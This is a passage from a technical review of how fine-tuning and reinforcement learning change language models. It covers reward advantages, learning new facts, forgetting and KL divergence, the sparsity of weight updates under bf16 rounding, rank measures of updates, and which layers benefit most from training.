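Ordinary RL has a plain mechanical reason for staying within the base model's reach. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, spell it out for the usual update, which compares each answer's reward r with the average for the group of answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation + a small constant)

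If every answer in the group fails, every reward is 0, so the average reward and every advantage are also 0. The prompt then contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. The model therefore learns least from the hardest problems during RL.

A few changes might get round this, including much longer training. ProRL, a 2025 recipe developed by Liu and colleagues, uses more steps and a broader mix of tasks, and periodically resets the reference model, the copy from which the KL penalty measures distance. They reported that the trained model solved problems the base model failed on even with extensive sampling. *What Broke & Why* states that it did not test this recipe.

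The cleanest evidence comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on strings of letters that change by fixed rules. One rule might turn b into dff, and the model also saw the reverse step, from dff back to b. In pretraining it saw only chains of such single steps. In RL it had to reduce a long string to one letter, and it was rewarded only if that letter was right. The step-by-step solutions to the harder problems didn't fit within the 256 tokens the model could write, so it generally had to merge steps to solve them, for instance by going from bae straight to a when the rules allow ae → c and then bc → a.

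With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of the 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, the model solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. Because the rules are known, the researchers could check every step. The successes came from valid merged steps that the model reused from problem to problem, so lucky guessing doesn't explain them.

In this experiment, merged steps became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps at around 12,500, so anyone who stopped early would have concluded that RL only sharpens abilities the model already has. Rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own successful answers, improved faster than RL at first and then stalled. A successful answer can contain an invalid shortcut that happened to do no harm, and SFT teaches the model to copy it. RL also trains on the failures,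 where invalid shortcuts are more common, and so makes them less likely.

Two fair objections are that a toy grammar is very different from a language model, and that RL built the merged steps out of rules the model already knew. Abdulsalam and colleagues partly answer the first with Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify Boolean circuits. After RL, it found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 before, and the shortcuts carried over to a pattern that training had never required. The second objection is correct, but it doesn't establish the strong form of the elicitation view, because people also build new methods out of steps they already know, and we normally call that learning. At a budget of 1,024 attempts, the Qwen3-4B result counts as creation by Li and Liu's definition.

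Another way around the problem is to supply some solutions from outside. Cai and colleagues sampled each model 256 times per training problem to find the limit of its ability, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then ran RL. They did this three times. Across five models and three maths benchmarks, plain RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts.

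The starting scores behind this result look too low. Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of one benchmark at the first attempt here, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for the base version of the same model. A tight limit on answer length or a strict answer format could produce such a gap. If so, the model may always have been able to solve some of the 226 problems but not to finish them in the allowed form. Plain RL also did better on that model than the average suggests, raising its pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the new method's 33.3%. Where the new method works, the teacher's solutions may explain much of the gain. That would still support the continued-learning view, which is about fine-tuning in general rather than RL specifically.

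The two sets of findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Short RL runs without outside information mostly make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Longer runs, or runs with a little outside information, can add new abilities, at least where the model already has the component skills.

### Teaching facts that pretraining left out

Facts should be an easier case, because reweighting can't reveal who won an election held after the training data ends. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024), the best-known early study, tested Google's PaLM 2-M to sort question-and-answer pairs into unknown facts and facts known to varying degrees, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of them. The model learned the unknown facts substantially more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it made more errors on previously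 known facts, and the increase was roughly linear in the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones.

One plausible explanation is that the model learns a habit along with the facts. Training it on an answer it hasn't already learned also trains it to state something it has no basis for, and it may then do the same elsewhere.

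Later in 2024, Raghavendra and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B on 100 news events from after its training data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question (which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?) and a multihop one (who is that artist's father?). They fine-tuned on the direct questions, with answers that first recalled the event, so only the multihop questions test whether the model can use what it learned. They did this with the base model and with a version they had first trained to reason through multihop questions about older facts.

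| Model and method | Multihop accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, before learning the events | 12% |
| Base model, further next-token training on the events | 16% |
| Base model, SFT on the events | 37% |
| Reasoning-trained model, before learning the events | 27% |
| Reasoning-trained model, SFT on the events | 55% |
| Reasoning-trained model, event placed in the prompt | 71% |

SFT clearly put new facts into the weights, and the model could sometimes reason with them. The evidence is weaker for the paper's further claim that reasoning training makes a model better at absorbing facts. The reasoning-trained model was already 15 points ahead before it was trained on any of the events, and SFT then added 28 points to its score and 25 to the base model's. That 3-point difference in gains is too small to be meaningful on a test of 100 questions.

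The fine-tuned models still recalled events that hadn't happened, and this was a major cause of their wrong answers to multihop questions. Reasoning training reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and putting the event in the prompt worked better than training on it. So fine-tuning can teach facts, but small amounts of SFT do so slowly and unreliably.

### Forgetting

If fine-tuning overwrites old abilities, the model should get worse at some tasks it could do before. Researchers usually check this by running unrelated benchmarks before and after training. Two methods can be compared fairly only if they score equally on the new task, because a method can avoid forgetting by changing the model too little to learn that task.

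*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on both learning and forgetting. They trained Llama-2 models on code and on maths, using either about 100,000 instruction examples or up to about 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining, and measured forgetting on three tests of common sense and school science. At the usual low ranks, models trained with LoRA learned substantially less than fully fine-tuned ones, most clearly on code, and kept more of their earlier abilities. This is roughly what one would expect if learning and forgetting both depend on how freely the weights can change.

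*RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, showed that the trade-off between learning a new task and forgetting old ones depends on how the model is trained. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, by SFT and by RL, with many settings for each. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, the RL models lost much less on unrelated benchmarks. The best predictor of forgetting they found was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured only on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods in a small image-classification experiment, and 71% in the language model.

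An example shows why RL tends to move less. Suppose that for some prompt the starting model gives a right answer in wording A with probability 0.30, a right answer in wording B with probability 0.01, and a wrong answer otherwise. RL rewards both wordings equally, so it raises them in proportion, perhaps to 0.87 and 0.03. SFT on examples that all use wording B might end at 0.02 and 0.88. Both models are now right 90% of the time. The KL divergence from the starting model,

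KL = Σ p₀(y) · log(p₀(y) / q(y))

is 1.0 for the RL model and 2.1 for the SFT model. The second has learned the task and has also unlearned its own way of putting things, which nobody asked for.

On this account, RL causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own answers, not because of the reward itself. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the small experiment by constructing SFT labels that were correct and as close as possible to the starting model's outputs. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. The link between KL and forgetting is still mostly a correlation, though, and the KL figure alone doesn't explain why a shift on maths prompts should predict losses on common-sense questions.

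Overwriting can also be difficult to do deliberately. Raghavendra and colleagues tried to teach their news events to the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B, which had learned to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. The model kept refusing, and its behaviour degraded when they tried to force the change, for example with a larger step size. However, later fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

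RL can still reduce the range of problems a model can solve, even though it does less harm to performance on unrelated benchmarks. In Cai and colleagues' tests, plain RL on maths lowered Llama-3.1 8B's pass@256 on one maths benchmark from 73.6% to 55.4%, while raising its pass@1 from 9.2% to 12.4%. Models trained with their own method solved 226 problems that had been out of reach, but failed on 38 that the starting models could solve.

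## How many weights change, and by how much

If fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities, a small or narrow change to the weights should be enough. If it is more training of the same kind as pretraining, the change should grow with the amount of training and have no particular limit. But neither view comes with a definition of "small". Researchers have measured how many entries of a weight matrix change, how large the overall change is, and how many independent directions it uses, and a change can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

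Two updates of the same size can differ in rank and in how many weights they change. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, adding 0.001 to every entry changes all 16.8 million of them, but the update has rank 1 because all its rows are the same. Adding 0.064 to only the diagonal entries changes just 0.02% of the matrix, yet that update has the full rank of 4,096. The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 4.096 for both updates.

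### Reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL, counting DPO and similar methods as RL. In ten such pairs, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. The RL changes were spread thinly over almost every matrix at every depth. In the four models checked for rank, the average update had at least 99.2% of the maximum possible rank, so an update can be sparse and still have nearly full rank, as in the diagonal example.

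They then repeated two training runs from the same starting points, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher than the originals, averaging 41.9% against 40.3% after DPO and scoring 72.2% against 69.8% on a maths test after RL. The other weights therefore didn't need to be trainable, although identifying them requires a full run first.

Mukherjee and colleagues think the updates are sparse mainly because RL trains on text to which the model already assigns high probability. SFT on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty had almost no effect on sparsity. Their explanation fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that training on a model's own answers changes it less. However, many of these comparisons use public models,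 which may also differ in step size and length of training.

RL appears to change only a few weights in large part because of the way computers store them, so the small number of changes doesn't by itself show that RL finds the weights that matter and leaves the rest alone.

### How rounding hides small updates

Most language models run in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. The bf16 numbers next to a weight w are therefore between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away, so rounding removes any update smaller than |w|/512 (Singh, 2026, *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*).

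Suppose a weight is exactly 1. The next larger bf16 number is 1.0078125, so the weight has to rise by about 0.0039, half the gap, before its stored value changes. In the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, the step size peaked at 0.0000005. A weight that moved by that much in the same direction every time would need about 7,800 updates to cross the halfway point. At the SFT peak of 0.00003, it would need about 130.

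Most weights are much smaller than 1, and the gaps between representable values are narrower for smaller weights. For a weight near 0.01, the gap is about 0.00006, and crossing it takes about 61 RL updates, or one or two SFT updates. SFT's larger updates could therefore explain much of why it changes more weights than RL does.

Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in fp32, a 32-bit format in which neighbouring numbers near 1 are only about 0.0000001 apart. Small updates add up in this master copy, which the software rounds to bf16 each time it runs the model. An update too small to change a bf16 weight by itself can therefore still contribute to a later change.

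Singh tested what happens without the master copy, using models that control robots. At a tenth of the default step size, one model, π0.5, succeeded on 5.1% of attempts when most of its trainable weights had no fp32 copy, and on 80.9% when all of them did. At the default step size, the figures were 89.0% and 97.7%. Updates too small to register one at a time evidently matter when they can accumulate. The training loss fell in every case, so it was of little use for detecting the problem.

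### Counts after a single step

RL systems often use one copy of the model for training and others for generating answers, and regularly send the new weights from the first to the rest. Engineers who want to send less data have therefore measured how much changes between transfers. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, did this for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. Across five kinds of RL, between 0.60% and 0.70% of the bf16 entries changed per synchronisation. More than 99.4% of the fp32 entries did. For one of the five runs they also counted the changes in two other formats:

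| Format of the weights | Entries changed per synchronisation |
|---|---|
| fp32 | 99.46% |
| fp16 (16 bits, finer than bf16) | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| fp8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

The optimiser's updates are the same in every row, so the number format alone accounts for the difference. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) also found that, in models from three families, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero at each step, but about 99% of the bf16 weights didn't change. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a little more of the weights change per step in other models, with 1.12% changing in Qwen3-4B, 1.85% in Qwen2.5-72B and 2.56% in Llama3-8B.

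The changes are also spread across most of the network. *SparseRL-Sync* found that about 95% of parameter blocks, such as weight matrices, had at least one changed bf16 entry at each synchronisation. Even among the experts, 98% of blocks changed at all ten consecutive synchronisations.

### Counts over a whole training run

Multiplying these figures by the number of steps would overstate the total for a training run, because the same entries keep changing. By the tenth synchronisation in *SparseRL-Sync*, roughly three quarters of the entries that changed had changed before. Small weights cross rounding boundaries more easily, which probably explains some of this repetition.

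Whole-run counts also depend on the test for "unchanged". Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For a weight near 0.0005, neighbouring bf16 numbers are only about 0.000004 apart, so the stored value can move by two places and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight, which amounts to checking whether the stored bits are identical. Here are some of their results:

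| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged after the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B base | SFT | 0.6% |
| The resulting SFT model | RL | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B base | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B base | RL | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL, three separate runs | 45.5% to 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, two versions | 38.4% and 36.3% |

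RL still leaves far more of the stored weights unchanged than SFT does, but the lowest share for RL is now 36%, not 68.5%. ProRL trained for much longer and changed more weights than any other RL run that Zhu and colleagues examined, as one would expect if RL's changes accumulate. This doesn't show that the extra changes produced the new abilities ProRL's developers reported.

Zhu and colleagues also raised the step size in RL, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They conclude that the sparsity largely reflects a consistent tendency for updates to fall in certain parts of each matrix. Five RL runs from the same starting model, on different data, changed many of the same entries. In one layer the overlap between pairs of runs was 55% to 60%, against 37% to 47% expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates of two RL models layer by layer and found that the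 updates did not share directions. Runs can apparently change the same entries in different ways, which would make sense if those entries register as changed partly because their values are small enough for bf16 to record the change.

### How many directions an update uses

Researchers count directions with the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

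n is the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. Each part measures how much of one pattern, v, is in the layer's input and adds a proportional amount of another pattern, u, to its output. The singular value σ is the strength of that connection, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. The squared singular values add up to the squared size of the update, so a part's σ² is often called its energy.

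Strictly speaking, rank is the number of singular values above zero. Almost any real update has full rank by this definition, because a little random variation is enough to make every singular value non-zero. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared several softer measures, including these two:

threshold count = (number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01·σ₁) / n

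stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²) / (n·σ₁²)

Suppose an update has 100 directions, one with a singular value of 10 and 99 with a singular value of 1. All 100 pass the threshold, so the threshold count is 100%. The energies (squared singular values) add up to 199. Dividing by the strongest direction's energy, 100, gives a stable rank of about 2, or 2% of the maximum. The update uses every direction but is highly concentrated, with about half its energy in one direction.

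Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, except the token embeddings, on 10,000 instruction examples. For comparison, he trained other copies on about as many tokens of Wikipedia, Python code, and Wikipedia with the words in random order. The noise baseline is the difference between two random initialisations of the same model.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Stable rank | Energy in the top direction |
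|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instruction data | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Update from Python code | 97.5% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Update from shuffled words | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |
| The pretrained weights | 97.6% | 17.8% | 2.2% |

The instruction update looks almost like noise by the threshold count, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its strongest direction holds about seven times as large a share of the energy. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that together hold most of the energy. The 1% threshold is also arbitrary. Raising it to 10% lowers the instruction update's count to 79%, compared with 96% for noise.

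This makes the "nearly full rank" of RL updates much less informative, since noise has nearly full rank too. Rounding may even account for some of the rank. In the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, 52% of the stored weights didn't change at all. Only 3% of the update's directions were stronger than anything Altaf's simulated rounding errors could produce, so he draws no conclusion about RL from this update.

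The shape of the update does not identify it as coming from instruction data. On a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the type of data did affect stable rank, but the instruction update fell between those from Wikipedia and code. The shuffled text gave the most concentrated update on both models, although a model can learn little from it beyond which words are common. Altaf couldn't explain why. A concentrated update is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned something simple or well targeted.

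A test with DPO shows even more clearly that weight updates can have similar stable ranks when models learn different things. Altaf trained one model on real preferences and another on the same pairs, but with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of them. The first model picked the preferred answer in 65% of new pairs and the second in 51%, which is about chance. The stable ranks of their updates were 5.3% and 5.5%.

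The data mostly affects the direction of an update. The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For two instruction runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B with different seeds and data samples, the cosine was 0.19, while for an instruction run and a Wikipedia run it was 0.006. The two instruction runs shared 19% of their examples, which may account for some of the agreement, but two Wikipedia runs that shared only 1% still had a cosine of 0.08.

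### An unchanged rank can hide a broken model

Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the weights themselves show post-training to be superficial. They measured the effective rank of the full weight matrices W, not of the update ΔW, before and after post-training:

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σₙ)

The effective rank is n if all n singular values are equal, and close to 1 if one is much larger than the rest. Wu and colleagues found that the effective rank stayed almost the same, at about 85% of the maximum.

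Altaf reproduced the measurement on two of their models. In Qwen3-0.6B, post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13%. He then added a random update to the base model, the same size as the real update in every matrix. This changed the effective rank by only 0.5%, but the model's score on GSM8K, a school maths test, fell from about 60% to 4–6%. The instruct model, which has the real update, scored 64.5%.

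The measure is so insensitive because adding ΔW to W can't move any singular value of W by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. When the update is small compared with W, the largest singular values of W therefore stay almost the same, however much the update changes the model's behaviour.

Another version of the test kept the real update's singular values but made their directions random. The model scored 5.8%, so an update with the right singular values can still ruin the model if its directions are wrong. Altaf tested the damage on only one small model and one task, but a single case is enough to show that an unchanged effective rank doesn't mean the change is superficial, though it doesn't show that post-training is deep.

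### Size, and what a cosine of 0.99 allows

The relative size of the update, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, is a better indicator of how much training a model has had. In the seven pairs of base and instruct models that Altaf measured, the update was between 1% and 13% of the size of the original weights. In OLMo 2 1B, which has a separate checkpoint for each stage, SFT changed the weights by 9.8%, DPO by 0.4% and RL by 0.3%. This decline roughly matches the smaller step sizes and datasets of the later stages.

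Specialist models trained on far more data moved much further. For Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which started from general Qwen2.5 base models, the update was between 89% and 156% of the size of the original weights. Altaf also compared the full weights before and after training:

cosine = ⟨W₀, W₁⟩ / (‖W₀‖·‖W₁‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The cosine was at least 0.99 for all seven instruct models, but only 0.20 to 0.60 for the specialists. The continued-learning view predicts this pattern, since a long enough second round of training can take a model far from where it started. The elicitation view is also consistent with it, because that view is about the short, general-purpose training that turns a base model into an assistant.

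A high cosine between the original and updated weights shows that they are close, but the model may still be broken. If the update is perpendicular to the original weights, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a change of about 14% of their size. The random update that ruined Qwen3-0.6B was about 13% of the size of the original weights, which would leave a cosine of roughly 0.99.

The cosine similarity between two models' weights is useful for checking that the models are related at all. The obvious base model for the released OLMo 2 1B SFT model had a cosine of 0.00 with it. The actual starting point was a checkpoint on another branch of the release. The difference between the two unrelated models had a stable rank of 7.7%, close to the 8.0% of the real SFT update, so the rank measures did not reveal that the base model was wrong.

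The size of an update affects behaviour, but not in one consistent way. When Altaf scaled the whole Qwen3-0.6B instruct update down to about three quarters of its size, the score on school maths rose from 62.3% to 65.8%. The score on a set of hard science questions seemed to fall by about three points, although that could be chance.

### Which directions affect behaviour

Zhu and colleagues propose that RL avoids the strongest directions of the pretrained weights. In their account, each RL step can change the model's outputs only a little, the structure left by pretraining directs that change towards weaker directions, and rounding then hides much of it. They rebuilt each matrix from its strongest directions and called the largest entries of the result its "principal weights". RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often.

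The researchers then restricted which weights RL could train. Training only the weights that were small or non-principal, about 70% of the total, followed ordinary RL closely and reached similar accuracy. Training only the principal half gave the slowest progress. In another test, they rotated parts of two layers without changing the model's function, and RL's preference for particular entries disappeared in those layers. They take this as evidence that the pretrained structure causes the preference. But a rotation also changes which entries are small, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of structure from that of rounding.

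Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, used the pretrained matrix's singular directions to split each finished update into a part that strengthens or weakens existing connections and a part that links inputs to outputs in new ways. Removing the first part lowered scores by at most 4.3 points in 24 of the 25 training stages that had clearly improved maths performance. The exception was a stage that trained a small model to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. After the removal, that model's score fell by 20.3 points, it often got stuck reconsidering its answer, and the average number of times it wrote "Wait" rose from 46 to 172.

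Their result supports the idea that most of the useful change lies in new combinations of existing patterns. But it is less surprising than it sounds, because in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, only 4,096 of the 16.8 million numbers that describe the update in this way are changes in strength. A random update would have 0.02% of its energy in those numbers, so removing them would normally do little. Qi and colleagues also found no clear difference between SFT and RL in how much they change the strengths, whereas Zhu and colleagues report much larger changes after SFT.

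LoRA and full fine-tuning do leave visibly different directions in the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the strongest singular vectors of models before and after training. LoRA often added a strong new one that was unlike any singular vector of the pretrained matrix, which they call an intruder dimension. Formally, a vector y from the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

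max over i of cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the pretrained singular vectors and ε is a chosen threshold. Such a vector can exist even if the pretrained vectors cover every possible direction, because it can be a mixture of many of them. An even mixture of 4,096 perpendicular vectors has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders among the ten strongest directions. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced them at ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048 in the maths model. Low rank probably contributes, since LoRA has to fit the whole change into a few directions. The step size and the scaling constant α also seem to affect how many intruders appear.

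These directions contribute to forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the intruders after training, the models got better at predicting text like their pretraining data and lost little on the new task. LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning at equal task accuracy, though with some settings it forgot more. It also tended to do worse when the researchers trained one model on a series of tasks, where intruders built up. Two models can therefore score the same on a task but differ in what they have forgotten. The effective rank of their updates didn't explain this difference.

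Weight measurements alone can't show whether fine-tuning elicits abilities or creates them. They do show that SFT changes most of the network and that the sparsity of RL updates depends heavily on number format. Both results are compatible with the elicitation view, because a few hundred bytes of instructions or examples can specify an update that changes nearly every weight. To find out what one part of an update does, researchers have to remove it, rescale it or prevent it from forming, and then test the model again.

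## What happens when only the late layers are trained

If fine-tuning mainly changes how a model presents knowledge it already has, training only the last few layers should often be enough, because the frozen earlier layers would already have computed the answer. Building new abilities should often require changes to earlier layers too, since later layers depend on their intermediate results. The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't strictly depend on late-layer training being enough, but people often picture fine-tuning as a thin new surface on a fixed model, and researchers can test that picture by freezing some layers and training the rest.

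### The older practice of training only the top

In image recognition, a standard way to reuse a network for a new task was to train a new output layer and freeze all the other layers. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, repeated a comparison of this method with training the whole network. The network had learned to classify small photographs of objects and animals, and the new task was to read digits from house numbers. Training only a new output layer got 35% of the digits right, while training the whole network got 94%. When Aguilar put the old output layer back, the network with the frozen layers still classified 63% of the old photographs correctly, while the one trained throughout classified only 6%.

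The frozen features evidently worked poorly for reading digits. But since the frozen layers hadn't changed, restoring the old task's output layer brought the old ability back. A language model normally uses the same output matrix for every task, so a change near the output can affect old tasks too.

Early language models seemed to follow the same pattern. In 2020, Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, mainly changed its top layers and left the lower ones stable (cited in Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026, *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*).

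However, in current models, the layers that change most when every layer is trained are mostly not the ones that work best when trained alone.

### Where full fine-tuning changes a model most

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, using Mistral 7B and four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. One of its measures, centred kernel alignment, shows how closely the patterns of similarity between texts match in two models. It is 1 if the patterns match and 0 if they are unrelated. In the largest OLMo 2 model, it stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 of 64 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the last. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 for most of the network and rose above 12 in the final five layers.

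They also fine-tuned models themselves and measured how far the attention matrices moved in each layer. In the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint, and passed 0.10 in the last layer. The early layers' attention weights therefore moved about half as far as the last layer's. This measurement didn't include the feed-forward matrices.

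The base and fine-tuned models' activations would probably differ more in later layers even if fine-tuning changed every layer's weights equally, because each layer receives the changes from the layers below and adds its own. Residual stream activations also get much larger near the end of both models, which inflates a plain distance between them but doesn't affect the alignment measure.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weights change most near the output because the error signal is strongest there and weakens on its way back. There are two reasons to doubt this conjecture. The residual stream gives the error signal a direct route to the first layer, and with AdamW a weaker gradient doesn't by itself mean a smaller update.

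To find out which changes mattered, the team swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT models. In one test on the 13-billion-weight model, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences amount to at most three questions in a thousand, which is far too small to show where an ability is located. The team reports the same overall pattern on other models and tests, but this is weak evidence for the paper's claim that new knowledge ends up in the middle layers.

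### Where training works best

Placement experiments are more informative because they train one part of the network and leave the rest unchanged. Zhao and colleagues divided each OLMo 2 model into five equal segments and put LoRA updates in some of them, keeping the total number of trainable weights about the same. They tested the models on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark.

The 7-billion-weight model scored 28% with updates in all layers and 37.5% with the same budget concentrated in one segment. (The paper calls this segment "upper-middle", but its own numbering makes it the second fifth from the input.) In the smallest model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. Training only the first fifth also did poorly on the 13-billion-weight model, giving 22%, compared with 27% for all layers and 30% for the middle three fifths.

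Concentrating a fixed budget in one segment also gives each trained matrix a higher rank, so the middle segments' advantage over training all layers may not come entirely from their position. This doesn't affect comparisons between single segments, because they all get the same budget.

A second study found an even larger penalty for training late layers. Gurses, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DiaBlo*, trained only certain blocks of each weight matrix, those along its diagonal. In one experiment they applied this method to eight of Llama3-8B's 32 layers at a time:

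| Layers trained | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|
| 0–7 (nearest the input) | 60.67% |
| 8–15 | 58.92% |
| 16–23 | 40.47% |
| 24–31 (nearest the output) | 31.63% |

Each row trains the same number of weights, so the 29-point gap between the first and last rows must come from where those weights are. Elsewhere in the paper, a run of the method without the eight-layer limit reached 67.68%, though its settings may have been somewhat different. Training the first quarter of the network therefore seems to have achieved most of what training all of it could.

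The two studies got different results for the earliest layers, which were among the worst places to train in OLMo 2 and the best in Llama3-8B. The studies used different models and training methods, and either could be the reason. In both, the last layers were a bad place to teach maths, even though full fine-tuning changes those layers the most.

Training only the late layers also seems to bring limited gains when the goal is closer to format and manners, where one might expect late layers to do well. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that, in preference tuning of Llama3.1-8B, training the top layers brought limited gains and training the bottom layers brought substantial ones. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes a test on Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, that used rank-1 updates in 16 layers at a time to try to make the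 model safer without damaging its reasoning. Layers 17–32 gave the best trade-off and matched training all layers on hard maths and science questions. Layers 5–20 and 25–40 did noticeably worse. The late group stopped eight layers short of the output and overlapped with the middle one, so the test gives little evidence about the very last layers.

### Translation and continued pretraining

Other tasks make it hard to name one best depth. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAX2*, trained Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been through post-training, to translate between 17 languages. They scored the translations by their overlap with reference translations:

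| Layers trained | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.91 | 35.26 |
| First 4 | 36.53 | 29.64 |
| First 15 | 27.93 | 17.79 |
| Last 4 | 25.98 | 33.79 |
| Last 15 | 28.92 | 36.39 |
| First 4, then last 15 | 32.82 | 38.02 |

Training the last 15 layers barely helped, and training the last four did some harm. Training the first four produced the best translations out of English but made translations into English much worse. Only the combination clearly improved both directions, so training late layers can help as part of a combination even when it achieves little alone.

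The team reasons that layers near the input mostly encode the source text and layers near the output mostly produce the translation. The results for the first four layers don't fit this very well. Better encoding should help the model read other languages, yet translation into English fell by 5.6 points while translation from English rose by 7.6.

Training a middle layer also worked badly here. When Gao and colleagues trained one layer at a time, training layer 20 of 36 caused a significant drop in translation quality. This may differ from the maths results because the model had already finished post-training, so an update could easily break something that worked. Full fine-tuning on the same data also made translation worse in most languages. The scores therefore reflect both how much the model learned and how much training damaged its existing abilities.

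Training only the late layers also works poorly with far more data than fine-tuning normally uses. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, continued the pretraining of Qwen3-0.6B on about 262 billion tokens of Chinese text. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam, the model scored 29.4% when they trained only the early half, 26.6% when they trained every layer, and 25.4% when they trained only the late half. On a second exam, the scores were 28.3%, 25.1% and 25.2%, in the same order.

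Both exams offer four choices per question, so guessing gets about 25%. Two of the three models scored close to that, and the third wasn't far above it. The results tables don't include a score for the starting model, so they don't show whether any of the runs improved it. Training the early half may just have done the least harm.

The early-half run also ended with a lower training loss than the full run, which trained everything. Full training can make any change that early-half training can, so the full run's higher loss suggests that its settings were poorly suited to it. All three runs used the same step size.

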